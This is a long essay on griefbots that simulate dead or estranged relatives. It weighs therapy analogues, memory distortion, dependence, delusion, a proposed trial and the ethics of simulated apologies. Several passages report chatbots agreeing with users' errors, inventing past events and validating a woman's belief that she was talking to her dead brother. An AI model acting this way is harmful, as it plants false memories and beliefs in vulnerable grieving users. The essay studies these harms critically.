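In imagery rescripting, a person imagines a remembered event turning out differently. According to *Sleep's role in updating aversive autobiographical memories*, she starts the session by closing her eyes and reliving the memory aloud, while the psychologist asks what she can see, hear and smell, until she reaches the most distressing part. She then imagines a different course of events. The daughter might picture her adult self walking into the room and standing between her father and the child.

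Lechner-Meichsner, Boelen and Hagenaars (2024), in *Imagery rescripting in the treatment of prolonged grief disorder*, report that the method is effective for symptoms linked to bad memories in several conditions, including PTSD, anxiety disorders and eating disorders. They suggest it for prolonged grief disorder as well. The usual theory is that it works by changing what the memory means to the person. Slofstra, Nauta and colleagues (2016), in *Imagery Rescripting*, propose that changing how the remembered scene looks could also be enough. If they are right, the daughter might get some relief from picturing her father as small and far away, without him saying anything.

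The new meaning doesn't have to be false. *When the present visits the past* describes a related treatment for PTSD, in which therapists have patients revisit the worst moment in memory and add something realistic, such as "I did not die" or "It was not my fault". A child isn't to blame when her father hits her, and a therapist can say so as herself. The daughter can hear this without an invented confession, although it might move her less coming from a therapist.

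Deliberately changing a memory raises a worry about its accuracy. Ganslmeier, Kunze and colleagues (2022) explain in *The dilemma of trauma-focused therapy* that psychologists have commonly assumed since the 1990s that therapy can distort memories and may even help create false ones. This matters in court because, if a survivor sues the offender, an expert may have to judge whether her testimony is based on something that really happened. A survivor who might testify could sensibly write down and date what she remembers before starting therapy.

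A rescripted scene tends to contain something impossible, such as a grown woman stepping into her own childhood, which gives her a way to tell it apart from the original memory. A simulated apology in her father's spelling, stored on the same phone as his real messages, contains nothing impossible to help her tell it apart from them.

### Strangers who speak for relatives

In family constellations, participants treat the replies as information about the family. *Perspective to Practice* describes group sessions in which unrelated people stand in for members of the client's family. The group leader moves them around the room, and they report what they feel in their bodies. Practitioners believe this reveals patterns the client didn't know about, including entanglements with ancestors.

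*Psychologic interventions in patients with the chronic dermatologic itch* recommends these seminars for people whose skin disease has a psychological side. It suggests that clients may find a traumatic event less stressful when they watch others act it out, and may learn safer ways to behave in stressful situations. Both ideas are plausible, and neither depends on the strangers being right about anything. But the article also lists revealing family secrets as a possible benefit, especially those connected with severe trauma. It proposes all of these benefits without supporting them with trials.

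Suppose the daughter attends a seminar where her grandmother is played by a woman who met her that morning and knows nothing about either grandparent. The woman says she feels sick whenever the man playing the grandfather comes near. The daughter could easily go home believing that her grandfather was violent and that her father learned it from him, since that would explain a great deal. If she then repeats the story to her aunt as a fact, it can hurt people who weren't there.

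A griefbot has several hundred of the father's real messages, so its guesses are somewhat better than those of a stranger at a seminar. The messages also make its bad guesses harder to dismiss. If the simulated father explained that his own father used to beat him, the daughter would have more reason to believe it than if the man at the seminar had said it, even if the persona file didn't mention it.

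### What a person using a chatbot alone would lack

The clinical methods share several conditions besides the figure on the screen. In the deepfake sessions and in AVATAR therapy, clinicians assess the patient first and prepare the conversation with her. A person who knows her history picks every reply and can change course, and someone talks to her afterwards. The conversations are short and few, and even the extended version of AVATAR therapy includes only about two hours with the figure. Psychologists guide imagery rescripting in the same way. No trial removed these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which of them a patient could do without.

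Software can easily copy some of them, with a few questions beforehand, a ten-minute limit and a closing talk out of character.

Deciding what the father should say next is much harder to copy. The therapist in AVATAR therapy watches the patient through a webcam, and can stop voicing the avatar and speak as herself as soon as he falters. In the new Dutch trial, a second therapist sits in the room with the patient. A chatbot that sees only text has to guess whether a long silence means that the daughter is thinking, crying or away from the screen. Barker suggests giving clients a heart-rate monitor or having a friend on call, which would help a little.

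Limiting the number of sessions also protects people who would like to continue. Meg said she would have chosen more sessions, with all of the boys who abused her. Hoek and colleagues describe a Dutch documentary in which a woman about to talk to a deepfake of her dead husband felt as if she were going on a date with him, and worried that she would want to do it more often. She could do it only when a therapist was available, whereas the daughter can open the app whenever she likes.

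AVATAR patients use one part of their treatment alone, listening at home to recordings of their conversations. Garety and colleagues say that some did this more than others. A recording can't produce an unexpected cruel remark or a new confession, so it is safer to take home than a figure that keeps generating replies. If a therapist helped the daughter through one difficult conversation with the simulated father, the software could save it for her to replay and prevent her from starting another.

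Most people who have considered the question want to keep a clinician in charge for now. Hoek and colleagues think deepfake therapy belongs in research, with a licensed therapist voicing the figure live, until someone has shown that it works. They call for clear rules before anyone uses it at home or connects it to a chatbot. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* would allow deepfakes of dead relatives only in research or specialist settings, with scripted messages, screening beforehand and an immediate stop if the patient reacts badly.

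AVATAR therapy may provide a direct test of replacing the therapist's voice. Garety and colleagues announced work on AI agents that could conduct the conversations, partly so that patients could practise between sessions. Psychotherapy Networker reports that a third trial, scheduled for 2027, will explore making the avatars fully autonomous. If patients do as well with autonomous avatars as with a therapist's voice, it will be much harder to argue that a person must choose every reply. The trial still might not show what happens to someone who has no clinical team and is asking about a real man's conscience.

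## How an invented answer can harm the person who hears it

Without a clinical team, the daughter would have to notice for herself if the simulated father's apology was harming her. She might come to remember him saying or doing things he never did, or turn to the simulation so often that her grief doesn't ease. In the worst case, she might come to believe that her father is really answering. Psychologists have run experiments on how chatbots alter memory, though not with griefbots. The evidence on lasting grief comes from interviews and a survey, and the best-documented evidence of delusion is a single case.

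### Altered memory

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "mnemonic distortion" for false material from a simulation becoming part of the user's memory of the dead person. She introduced the term in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), Ward argues that one reply may mix recorded, inferred and invented claims on the same screen and in the same voice, so the user can't easily tell which parts are real. She calls this mixing "boundary conflation".

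Ward compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well. Much of the book matches what you already know, so you also believe the parts that are new to you, including some the biographer invented. She thinks griefbot users are especially vulnerable to this. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, they assume a source that answers back is more capable than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their judgement.

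A biography is safer than a simulated father, because a biographer who gets the familiar facts right has probably done some research, which is a reason to trust the unfamiliar ones. The simulation gives the right football team because the man's daughter typed it into the persona file. If she entered 40 facts and the simulation repeated all 40, she would still not know how often it is right about anything else.

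Some users say they want only a feeling of closeness from a griefbot, not information. Ward replies that the system produces new content whatever the user wants. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, whereas a photograph of him contains no new claims. But Ward doesn't think griefbots always distort memory; she thinks the risk depends on how developers design them.

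The clearest example so far comes from Li and Lan's interviews with 26 people in China, aged 17 to 40, who had each talked to a simulation of someone who had died. One woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The simulation replied that it had been very windy that day, and that she had told her granddaughter to wear a scarf, but her granddaughter had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this. She wondered if she had forgotten it or if the software had invented it, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

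The same woman had kept family troubles out of the persona file, so even a careful user can end up unsure of her own past. She at least noticed, but interviews can't reveal the details that users accept without question, because people can't report a false memory they believe is true.

Other interviewees described less dramatic changes. One felt that talking to her simulated grandmother had deepened memories that were vague when she tried to recall them alone. Li and Lan point out that a simulation repeats what its user entered, which strengthens those memories more than others. A 40-year-old woman admitted that she was forgetting her father's stubbornness and sternness because she didn't want him "to become like that." A young man showed his simulated grandfather new photos of their village, and felt as if the old man were still alive and their relationship were continuing.

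People idealise the dead even without software. Li and Lan interviewed each person once and had no record of what anyone remembered before using the simulations, so the interviews can't show how much the simulations added. Still, the case of the stern father suggests a risk for the daughter. Her father denied the beatings, and if her memory of them softens, she may start to doubt that they happened.

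Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly because the researchers know what really happened. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then asked most of them questions about it, five of which were misleading. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although they had arrived on foot. Participants answered on a survey form, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a chatbot that ran on a language model and agreed with their mistakes. A control group got no such questions.

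The agreeing chatbot misled people on 36.4% of their answers. It produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. A week later, the number of false memories hadn't fallen, and people were still more confident in them than the control group was.

The daughter could easily ask her simulated father a leading question, such as "You felt terrible afterwards, didn't you?" A sycophantic simulation would agree and might add that he used to sit in the car and cry. The chatbot in the experiment also confirmed what the person had just said and built on it.

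A chatbot can also introduce the error itself. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that chatbots that slip small pieces of misinformation into a conversation also increased false memories, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. A plain summary can do the same. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno in which people watched a short animation of a car hitting a pedestrian. When they then read an AI summary that got a detail wrong, their memory of the clip shifted towards the summary.

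These participants had no stake in what they saw, and most people would remember their own childhood much better than a stranger's robbery. But childhood memories are old and patchy, and the daughter has nothing like the video to check them against. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one interviewee suggested that a griefbot could help a child who only vaguely remembers a dead parent. That child would be worse off than the daughter, because she might have almost no memories of her own to check the simulation's stories against.

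The apology itself may be less likely to distort the daughter's memory than the details around it. She knows that her father was dead when the simulation apologised, so she is unlikely to remember the apology as something he said in life. But a line such as "I nearly told you at your wedding" describes a moment that could have happened, and years later she might remember him hesitating by the door. A designer who allows an apology should therefore still prevent the simulation from inventing past events to accompany it.

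Defenders of griefbots can answer that people rebuild their memories all the time, and that if a memory is going to change anyway, a kinder version may be easier to live with. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist writes that she doesn't trust memories of her own life and has no better reason to trust her memories of someone she has lost. Ward accepts this, and also that imagining a dead parent's reaction or hearing a sibling's version can change what we remember.

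Philosophers have made a version of this case for memory distortions in illness. People with some neuropsychological disorders fill gaps in their memories with flattering falsehoods. In *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, Bortolotti and Sullivan‐Bissett (2018) argue that these false beliefs support people's confidence and well-being, and help their thinking in ways nothing else could, such as by keeping them in conversation with others. The beliefs also make them less reliable about their own lives. The argument is strongest for people who have no better way to get the benefit. The daughter's memory is intact, and in therapy she could come to see her father differently without forming false beliefs about him.

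Unlike the model behind the simulation, her brother was in the house, and she can ask him what he saw and why he thinks so. If the model invents a scarf, probably nobody is worse off, and a grieving woman may enjoy the story. But an invented answer about who knew of the beatings could turn her against an innocent aunt.

The user may notice the problem when she quotes her father but can't say when he said it, when relatives don't recognise a story she tells, or when she reads her old diary and is surprised by how harsh he was.

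### Dependence and avoidance

Grieving is partly learning that someone has gone. According to Practical Ethics' *On grief and griefbots* (2023), a close bond teaches the brain to expect that the other person will always be around. After a death, this expectation conflicts with memories of the funeral or of hearing the news. The brain updates it slowly through grieving, which is why people still reach for the phone to call someone who has died.

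Suppose the daughter reaches for her phone and the simulated father answers. Her pain drops within seconds, so she is more likely to open the app the next time it comes. Each time she does, she misses a chance to find out that the pain would have passed without it. Getting a reply from her father also reinforces the expectation she has to unlearn. The treatment for prolonged grief described earlier has clients do nearly the opposite, by retelling the death and going back to places they avoid.

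An invented apology may also lead her to keep asking for another. It comforts her on Monday, but on Tuesday she remembers what he was like, doubts that he would ever have said it, and asks again. People who seek reassurance about an illness often behave this way, and more reassurance seldom ends their doubt. A faithful denial might not stop her either, since she might keep rewording the question in the hope that he gives in.

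Manevich and Haber cite work on the brain's reward system that describes addiction-like features in prolonged grief disorder. They think repeated contact with a simulation could plausibly reinforce a mourner's attachment, but say nobody has yet established this.

Manevich and Haber describe a 2023 study by Kawashima, Kempe and Koga that is the closest thing to evidence of effects over time. Bereaved people who wanted to maintain a digital bond with the dead person had higher levels of prolonged grief about five months later. But the study measured only the wish for such a bond, and many people who have that wish never use a griefbot. Yearning for the dead person is also a central symptom of prolonged grief, so a strong wish for a digital bond may be a sign that the grief is already severe.

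A made-up example shows how differences in grief severity could produce the result even if no technology caused harm. In it, 60 of 100 people with severe grief want a digital bond, as do 20 of 100 people with mild grief. Five months later, 40% of the severe group and 5% of the mild group have prolonged grief disorder, whether or not they wanted the bond.

| | Number of people | With the disorder five months later |
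|---|---|---|
| Wanted a digital bond | 80 | 25 (31%) |
| Didn't want one | 120 | 20 (17%) |

The people who wanted the bond do much worse, even though the wish, by construction, had no effect on them. Researchers can adjust for how severe the grief was at the start, but loneliness, a sudden death or some other cause could still explain both the wish and the worse outcome. The finding does support asking about grief before someone starts, since the keenest customers may be the most vulnerable. The risk also depends heavily on the kind of death. Lu and colleagues cite estimates that 9.8% of people develop the disorder after a natural bereavement, and 49% after an unnatural or traumatic one.

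However, some people who have used griefbots say they helped. Most of Li and Lan's interviewees reported relief. One had tried to talk about her grandfather with a friend, who told her that what's done is done. Another felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she missed her grandmother terribly, she called the simulation and felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better," she said. In another set of interviews, which Manevich and Haber also describe, bereaved people called their conversations a safe space, and some found them easier than talking to a therapist or close family. They saw the bots as a temporary addition to the support they got from other people.

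The reply to the worry about dependence is therefore strong. Keeping some bond with the dead is a normal part of mourning, and a person who can't talk to anyone else may grieve better with a simulation than in silence. The granddaughter's case is encouraging because she was relieved without being deceived. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports a small study which suggests that emotional fit may matter more than perfect accuracy in making a griefbot feel real. This makes it easier for a simulation to comfort mourners, but it also means that a simulation can feel real to them even when its answers are false.

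These accounts have the opposite gap from the survey. Li and Lan recruited people on social media who discussed digital mourning and had practiced it for at least a month. Someone who tried a griefbot once, felt sick and deleted it would not have qualified. People can also honestly report relief after every conversation even if their grief does not improve over the year.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of griefbots, so we can't yet say whether they prolong grief, shorten it or make little difference on average.

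How a person uses a griefbot matters more than how many minutes she spends with it. It is worrying if the daughter opens the app whenever she feels a pang of grief, cancels plans to stay in with it, or has tried to stop and couldn't. One of Li and Lan's interviewees called the simulation a crutch that could support her for a moment. Someone with a crutch should be walking further each month, and a griefbot user should similarly be able to name something she does now that she couldn't do a few months ago.

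### False belief

Most users know that the dead person isn't there. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her records show that the chatbot validated and encouraged the idea, and told her "You're not crazy." She became so agitated that she needed hospital treatment. Her delusions went away on antipsychotic medication.

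Her other risk factors were a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, a recent lack of sleep, and a history of depression and anxiety. Stimulants and lack of sleep can each contribute to psychosis without any chatbot. Three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back to the stimulant and continued to use chatbots intensively, the psychosis returned and she went into hospital again.

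We can't tell from one case which of these causes was necessary. The chatbot may have started the delusion or fed one that was already forming. She was using a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had set up to speak as her brother. This makes the case more troubling in one respect, because a griefbot has the dead person's name and turns of phrase and would have given a user in her condition more to build on.

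The case also shows how a user and a chatbot can build a false belief together. The user suggests that her brother left something of himself in the machine, the chatbot says the idea is meaningful, and she takes its answer as confirmation. The same kind of agreement produced the false memories of the robbery, but far more is at stake here. An invented answer to "Is it really you?" is therefore much worse than an invented opinion about the news.

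I expect delusions of this kind to be rare among griefbot users. Few cases have been documented compared with the number of people who now use chatbots. Many healthy bereaved people also sense the dead person in the room or hear their voice, and it passes. Psychotic people have long heard messages from radios and televisions, and chatbots may just be the latest subject of such delusions. But the comparison with television understates the risk, because a chatbot replies to the user's theory about it.

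It should count as a warning sign if she can no longer step back from the simulation, but feeling that her father is close or saying goodnight to it should not. One of Li and Lan's interviewees put the simulation's memory lapses down to his uncle's age, though the interviewee may only have been playing along. Other users told Li and Lan that a wrong memory broke the spell, but if a user explains away every error, no mistake can remind her that she is talking to software. The danger is greater if she stops sleeping, finds hidden messages in the replies, or begins to act on instructions from the dead.

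### What to monitor

A provider should measure grief before the first conversation, because later scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. One suitable questionnaire is the PG-13-Revised, which Prigerson, Boelen and colleagues validated in 2021. It asks about ten symptoms, including yearning, disbelief and avoiding reminders of the death. The person rates each from 1 to 5, for a total of 10 to 50. A score of 30 or more points to prolonged grief disorder if the death was at least a year ago and the symptoms seriously interfere with the person's life.

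The daughter could repeat the scale after one month, three months and six. A single high score might only reflect her father's birthday, but two rises in a row would be a reason to pause the simulation and have a clinician talk to her. Much of the scale concerns missing someone, so a woman who is mostly angry with her father could score low and still be getting worse. The daughter therefore also needs measures of trauma symptoms and of unfinished business.

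Testing whether the simulation has changed her memory of her father takes more preparation. Before she starts using it, she writes down and dates what she remembers of him, especially the events she wants to raise with the simulation. After three months, the software shows her 20 statements about him that aren't in her account. Ten come from the simulation's invented answers, and ten are equally plausible but new to her. For each one, she says whether she knows it from him, from the simulation or from someone else, or doesn't know it at all. If she attributes four of the invented statements to her real father, but only one of the new ones, the simulation probably led to about three of those four answers. The software should then show her which statements were false, because the test has just repeated them to her.

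To check for dependence, the software can record when she opens it and ask how she felt just before. It can also suggest a week off and ask afterwards how it went. The data could stay on her phone, since few people would want a company to have a record of their worst nights.

A plain question detects false belief better than a hidden classifier. The software could step out of the father's role and ask how sure she is, from 0 to 100, that the father himself is aware of her messages. Someone with religious beliefs may give a high number every time, so a sudden rise is more informative than the number itself. The software should also ask how she slept last night.

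Somebody has to read these answers and be able to act on them. Nobody is in that position with the free add-on that simulates a former girlfriend, or with an ordinary chatbot that has a description of a father pasted into it.

### A trial of comforting, faithful and third-person replies

A trial could settle much of this argument. Researchers would recruit adults who lost someone at least a year ago and want that person to answer for something specific. They would build every simulation with the same model and the same kinds of material, and randomly assign participants to one of four groups.

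- In the comforting group, the simulation grants the apology, forgiveness or approval that the participant asks for.
- In the faithful group, it answers as the record suggests the person would have, even if that means an evasion or a refusal.
- In the third-person group, it talks about the person and what the record contains, but never speaks as them.
- The last group spends the same time with the original messages and photographs and has no simulation.

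Without the last group, the researchers could learn which reply is best but not whether any reply is better than none. Grief usually eases with time, so all three simulations might look helpful even if they had no effect.

Each participant would have six weekly 20-minute sessions, with a clinician available. Raters who don't know which group each participant is in would check samples of the replies against the persona files, because the comparison would be worthless if the "faithful" simulation started apologising. The main outcome would be the grief score six months after the last session. Scores from the first week matter too, since the comforting reply could easily lead to better scores at first but worse ones later. The researchers would also repeat the memory test and ask whether participants had talked to a living person about the matter.

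People might leave the faithful group more often, as patients may have done when therapists had them confront an abuser in an empty chair. The analysis should therefore include everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. If it counted only those who finished, a harsh simulation could look good because the people it hurt had left.

The trial would have to be large. In the Bosnian study, speaking to an empty chair reduced traumatic grief by 0.37 standard deviations more than a supportive group did. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 115 people in each group, from 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.37². If one in five drops out, that becomes 144 in each group and 576 across all four groups. The difference between two kinds of reply may well be smaller. If it were 0.2 standard deviations, each group would need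 392 people before allowing for dropouts.

A first trial should involve people with lesser grievances, such as a father who never approved of their career. Starting with people like the daughter would be wrong, because nobody knows whether a simulated denial from a violent father would strengthen her or set her back. Clinicians would also have to screen out people at risk of psychosis, who are most likely to develop a false belief.

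Even then, the trial would provide little information about rare harms. If none of the 432 people who used a simulation became deluded, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 432, or about 0.7%, by the usual rule for estimating risk when no cases occur. Among a million similar users, that would be nearly 7,000 people. Companies would have to keep collecting reports of such cases after release, as drug manufacturers do.

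## What is owed to the person represented, and whether an apology can be made for them

Even if such a trial found that the comforting reply helped people, the daughter might still wonder whether she had received an apology. Apologising is something a person does, and her dead father can no longer do it, even though a simulation of him can write "I'm sorry" as fluently as a living father could.

### What an apology requires

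In a full apology, a person admits what he did, accepts the blame, regrets it and commits himself to doing better. The philosopher Nick Smith gives a longer list in *I Was Wrong* (2008), which includes agreeing with the victim about the facts and acknowledging each harm separately. Most everyday apologies leave something out. "I wasn't always easy to live with" doesn't name a specific wrong, and "I'm sorry you feel that way" accepts no blame.

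The person who apologises also needs standing, which normally means having done the wrong. The daughter's neighbour can be sorry that her father hit her, but he can't apologise for it. Her mother can apologise for failing to stop him, because that failure was her own. If she says she is sorry for what he did, she is expressing sympathy or shame, and the blame stays with him.

J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) helps to explain why the speaker matters so much. Saying "I promise" or "I apologise" makes a promise or an apology, rather than describing one, provided the right person says it in the right circumstances. Austin noticed that such words are hollow when an actor speaks them on stage, so a stage wedding doesn't marry the actors. A simulation is in much the same position. It can depict the father apologising, perhaps very movingly, without anyone having apologised.

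That would be wrong if the simulation were the father, and some advertising hints that it is. The griefbot company YOV tells customers that they never have to say goodbye. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* (2025) argues that they do have to. In one of its thought experiments, Mara brings her newborn home and bonds with him for a week, until a kidnapper swaps him for a similar baby. She doesn't notice, but her relationship with the second baby is a new one. A relationship continues only if it is with the same individual, and a chatbot can't be the same individual as the dead person. Developers can build it while the father is alive, and if it were him, there would then be two of him. Nothing in the software changes when he dies, so there is no reason to think it becomes him then.

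The paper also argues that language models don't understand what they write. That claim is much more disputed, but the point about apology doesn't depend on it. Suppose the father had a twin with the same temperament, opinions and turns of phrase, who understood every word he said. The twin still couldn't apologise for beatings the father gave.

People sometimes apologise through someone else. A lawyer can read out a client's letter, and a prime minister can apologise for an earlier government because the state that did the wrong still exists. In both cases the authority comes from the wrongdoer. If the father had left a letter admitting everything, a simulation that delivered it word for word would be passing on a real apology, though he could no longer act on it. But he didn't authorise anyone to apologise for him by sending several hundred texts about lifts and birthdays.

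### Forgiving on behalf of a dead victim

The same difficulty arises when the user has something to regret, because then the represented person is the victim. The best-known example is from Simon Wiesenthal's *The Sunflower*. While Wiesenthal was a prisoner of the Nazis, a dying SS soldier told him about taking part in a massacre of Jews and begged him, as a Jew, for forgiveness. Wiesenthal left the room without answering. He later asked others what they would have done, and many replied that only the murdered could have forgiven the man.

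Some philosophers think this is too strict. Glen Pettigrove, in *The Standing to Forgive* (2009), argues that people other than the direct victim can sometimes forgive. A murdered man's sister can certainly forgive the killer for her own loss, and perhaps her closeness to her brother lets her forgive the wrong done to him too. But she would be giving up her own resentment, whereas a simulation of her brother has none of its own and can't give up his.

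Some users who ask for forgiveness may need something else. The granddaughter who had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead hadn't wronged anybody by thinking so. Reassurance may have been what relieved her, and a friend could honestly have told her that her grandmother would have understood. A man who stole from his mother and asks her simulation to forgive him is in a different position, because he did wrong her. A model that writes "it's all right, love" is granting forgiveness that only she could have given.

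### What people expect from an apology

The daughter has imagined her father's apology for years, and she may be overestimating what it would do for her. In *How Important Is an Apology to You?* (2011), De Cremer, Pillutla and Reinders Folmer had people play a game in which they could pass €10 to a partner. The researchers tripled the money, and the partner sent back only €5. Some participants then received an apology, while others imagined receiving one. Those who imagined it valued it much more. People also trusted their partner more after an imagined apology than after a real one.

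Losing a few euros to a stranger is very different from a violent childhood, but an obvious explanation would apply to the daughter too. People imagine the apology they want, while a real one comes in someone else's words and doesn't undo the loss. A sycophantic model might write something closer to the imagined apology than any real father would manage. Its apology could also disappoint her badly after forty years of waiting.

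An imagined apology can still be useful. In *Apology and Restitution* (2020), Witvliet and colleagues had people imagine being robbed, with or without a thorough apology and with or without getting their property back. Imagining either the apology or the restitution made people more forgiving. This fits with the therapy cases in which an imagined parent said the right thing, but in the experiment the crime was imagined too.

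People who receive an apology are also poor judges of it. In *Target and Observer Differences in the Acceptance of Questionable Apologies* (2007), Risen and Gilovich staged an offence, after which the offender apologised spontaneously, apologised only under pressure, or didn't apologise. Onlookers thought less of the coerced apology, but the people wronged reacted to both apologies in much the same way. So the daughter might accept an apology that her brother, reading over her shoulder, would find worthless. A designer who asks outside raters to judge a simulated apology could also get harsher ratings than users would give.

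None of these studies used an apology from an imitation of the wrongdoer. It would be easy to add one to the money game. After the partner sends back €5, some participants would get an apology from a model they know is only imitating the partner. If they valued it no more than getting no apology, that would suggest standing matters to people in practice as well as to philosophers.

### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

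So far the father has appeared only as someone who can't apologise. He might also have a complaint, since the simulation attributes words to him that he never said and he can't object.

Epicurus gave the oldest reason for dismissing this complaint when he argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist once it comes. Harm needs a victim, and the dead no longer exist to be one. James Stacey Taylor defends a modern version in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012).

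Joel Feinberg answered this kind of argument in *Harm to Others* (1984) by arguing that people have interests that reach beyond their own experience. A woman who wants her children to thrive wants more than to believe that they are thriving. If someone secretly ruins her reputation while she lives abroad, he has harmed her even if she never finds out. Feinberg thought the same interest could be defeated after her death.

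That leaves the problem of when the harm happens. Feinberg borrowed an answer from George Pitcher, who said that the victim is the woman as she was when alive. If the world ended during the next presidency, it would already be true today that the current president is the second-to-last, though nothing would have traveled back in time to make him so. In the same way, a lie told about the woman next year makes it true that, while she was alive, she cared about something that was going to fail.

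This seems right about some interests, and most people act as if it were, keeping promises to the dying even when nobody would know if they didn't. But someone who agrees with Epicurus can explain the same behaviour by its effects on the living, who want to trust that others will respect their own wishes one day. The disagreement may never end, and *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) lists who can be harmed among the questions that the law hasn't settled either.

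Patrick Stokes's objection doesn't depend on interests. He thinks we wrong the dead when we treat them only as a means to our own ends. Buben (2025), in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, agrees and distinguishes recollection, which keeps us aware of the person we have lost, from replacement, which fills the gap they left. He worries about simulations that play "pre-ordered roles in our lives", such as the parent who would have been proud of us. He compares this to dating too soon after a spouse's death, which many people find distasteful because it seems to undervalue the person who died.

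Krueger and Osler, in *Communing with the dead online*, find this less pressing. They argue that users know a chatbot has no life of its own and treat the conversation as make-believe, much as people have always talked to the dead in their heads. Buben replies that they mistake what the worry is, because a widow can know that her husband is dead and still use what he left behind as a substitute for him.

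The daughter is an awkward case for Buben because her father was never apologetic, so the simulation isn't taking over a role he left when he died. Although one could say it is worse to replace him with something unlike him, it is hard to believe that she would wrong him by picturing him sorry while she washes up, and therapists have encouraged clients to do much the same. If the software is different, it is because it produces a record in his name, built from his own messages, that she can reread and other people can see.

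### A false confession and a kinder abuser

Those other people may have the clearest complaint, because each member of the father's family has a stake in what the others believe about him. We can compare the three views using two opposite ways of getting him wrong.

Suppose a cousin remembers a man hitting her at a family party and asks the simulated father if it was him. It was her uncle, but the model's persona file describes the father as violent, so it produces a false confession. On Feinberg's view this wrongs the father, who had an interest in not being blamed for things he didn't do. Someone who thinks the dead can't be harmed can still object, because the uncle escapes blame and the father's widow has another reason to feel ashamed.

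Now suppose the simulation errs in the father's favor instead, and portrays a man who was secretly ashamed all his life and nearly confessed several times. The father would have been delighted with this portrait, and it hardly defeats any interest of his. The daughter's brother, whom he also hit, is the one with a complaint. If she forwards the conversation to the family, their aunt, who never believed either of them, could take it as proof that their father was a decent man who made mistakes.

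The usual test is whether the represented person would object. This rules out a false confession but not a flattering portrait, so a designer also has to ask who else lived through the same events.

The apology the daughter wants contains a little of both errors. He did hit her, so what he confesses to in it is true, and his interest in keeping up a lie doesn't deserve much protection. But the apology falsely presents him as having confessed. He denied the beatings to her in writing, which was a second wrong, and an apology only for hitting her would treat that denial as if it had never happened.

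If only the daughter ever reads the apology, her father's claim against her seems weak, but it gets stronger as the audience grows. Kozlovski and colleagues mention the Shotline, a campaign in which parents used AI voices of people killed by guns to lobby the US Congress for reform. Another of their examples is an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, who was killed in the Parkland school shooting. His parents supported the avatar, and a journalist interviewed it. Politicians and viewers who never met the children can't tell how much of each speech came from the children, though the parents may well be right about what their children would have wanted.

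### Consent, and people who can still object

Asking for consent before death would avoid some of these problems. Kozlovski and colleagues imagine Anne Clark, who spends her last years giving journals, recordings and long interviews to a project that will simulate her for her family. She has clearly agreed to be simulated for them, but she might be happy for her grandchildren to hear her stories and appalled if the simulation apologised to her sister or chatted on social media. It would be better to ask her about particular subjects, including whether the simulation may apologise, forgive or give a blessing in her name.

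The father never agreed to be simulated. Hoek and colleagues, writing about deepfake therapy, think it would be unethical to use a dead person's image if he objected while alive. If he didn't object, or nobody knows what he wanted, they would allow it when it clearly benefits the patient. They also suggest talking to other relatives first. By that standard, the daughter's case is weaker outside therapy, because nobody has shown that a simulated apology at home has clear benefits.

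A living person can speak for themselves, so a builder has less excuse for guessing what they want. A man who simulates his former girlfriend could ask her. If she says no and he goes ahead, he is overriding an actual refusal and making an imitation of her talk to him after she has chosen to stop. It is hard to see what could outweigh her refusal, since even if he misses her very much, he can grieve for the relationship without a replica.

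Abuse is the exception that Hoek and colleagues consider most carefully. An offender is unlikely to agree to appear in his victim's therapy, and requiring his consent would give him a veto over her treatment. They accept that he has interests, since the figure on the screen may say things he disagrees with and a leaked video could damage his reputation. They conclude that the patient's interest can still outweigh his if the therapy works, less intrusive treatments have failed and a therapist is in charge.

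They add that the clinic should store the deepfake locally and securely, use video software made for therapy, and either watermark the picture or keep the therapist's own voice, so that anyone who sees a leaked recording can tell it is fake. They also say victims shouldn't put themselves in danger to get a photograph of the offender. These conditions seem reasonable. A person who simulates her living abuser on her phone would meet almost none of them, but that doesn't make her the wrongdoer. He has little right to complain about a private conversation in which she tells an imitation of him what he did. He would have a serious complaint if she posted the imitation's "confession" as though he had made it.

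### Christopher Pelkey's forgiveness

The Arizona sentencing hearing shows what can happen when an invented answer is used outside the family. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he came before Judge Todd Lang for sentencing on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people had sent in written statements about Pelkey and ten spoke at the hearing. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, then played the video she had scripted.

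The avatar first explained that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It ended by saying that it was going fishing.

The family was angry and had asked for the maximum sentence, but the avatar said things "that would never come out of my mouth," Wales said in Newser's *AI Version of Dead Man Addresses His Killer*. She deserves credit for scripting her brother's view instead of her own. Griefbot users may not be as careful to keep their own wishes out of the script.

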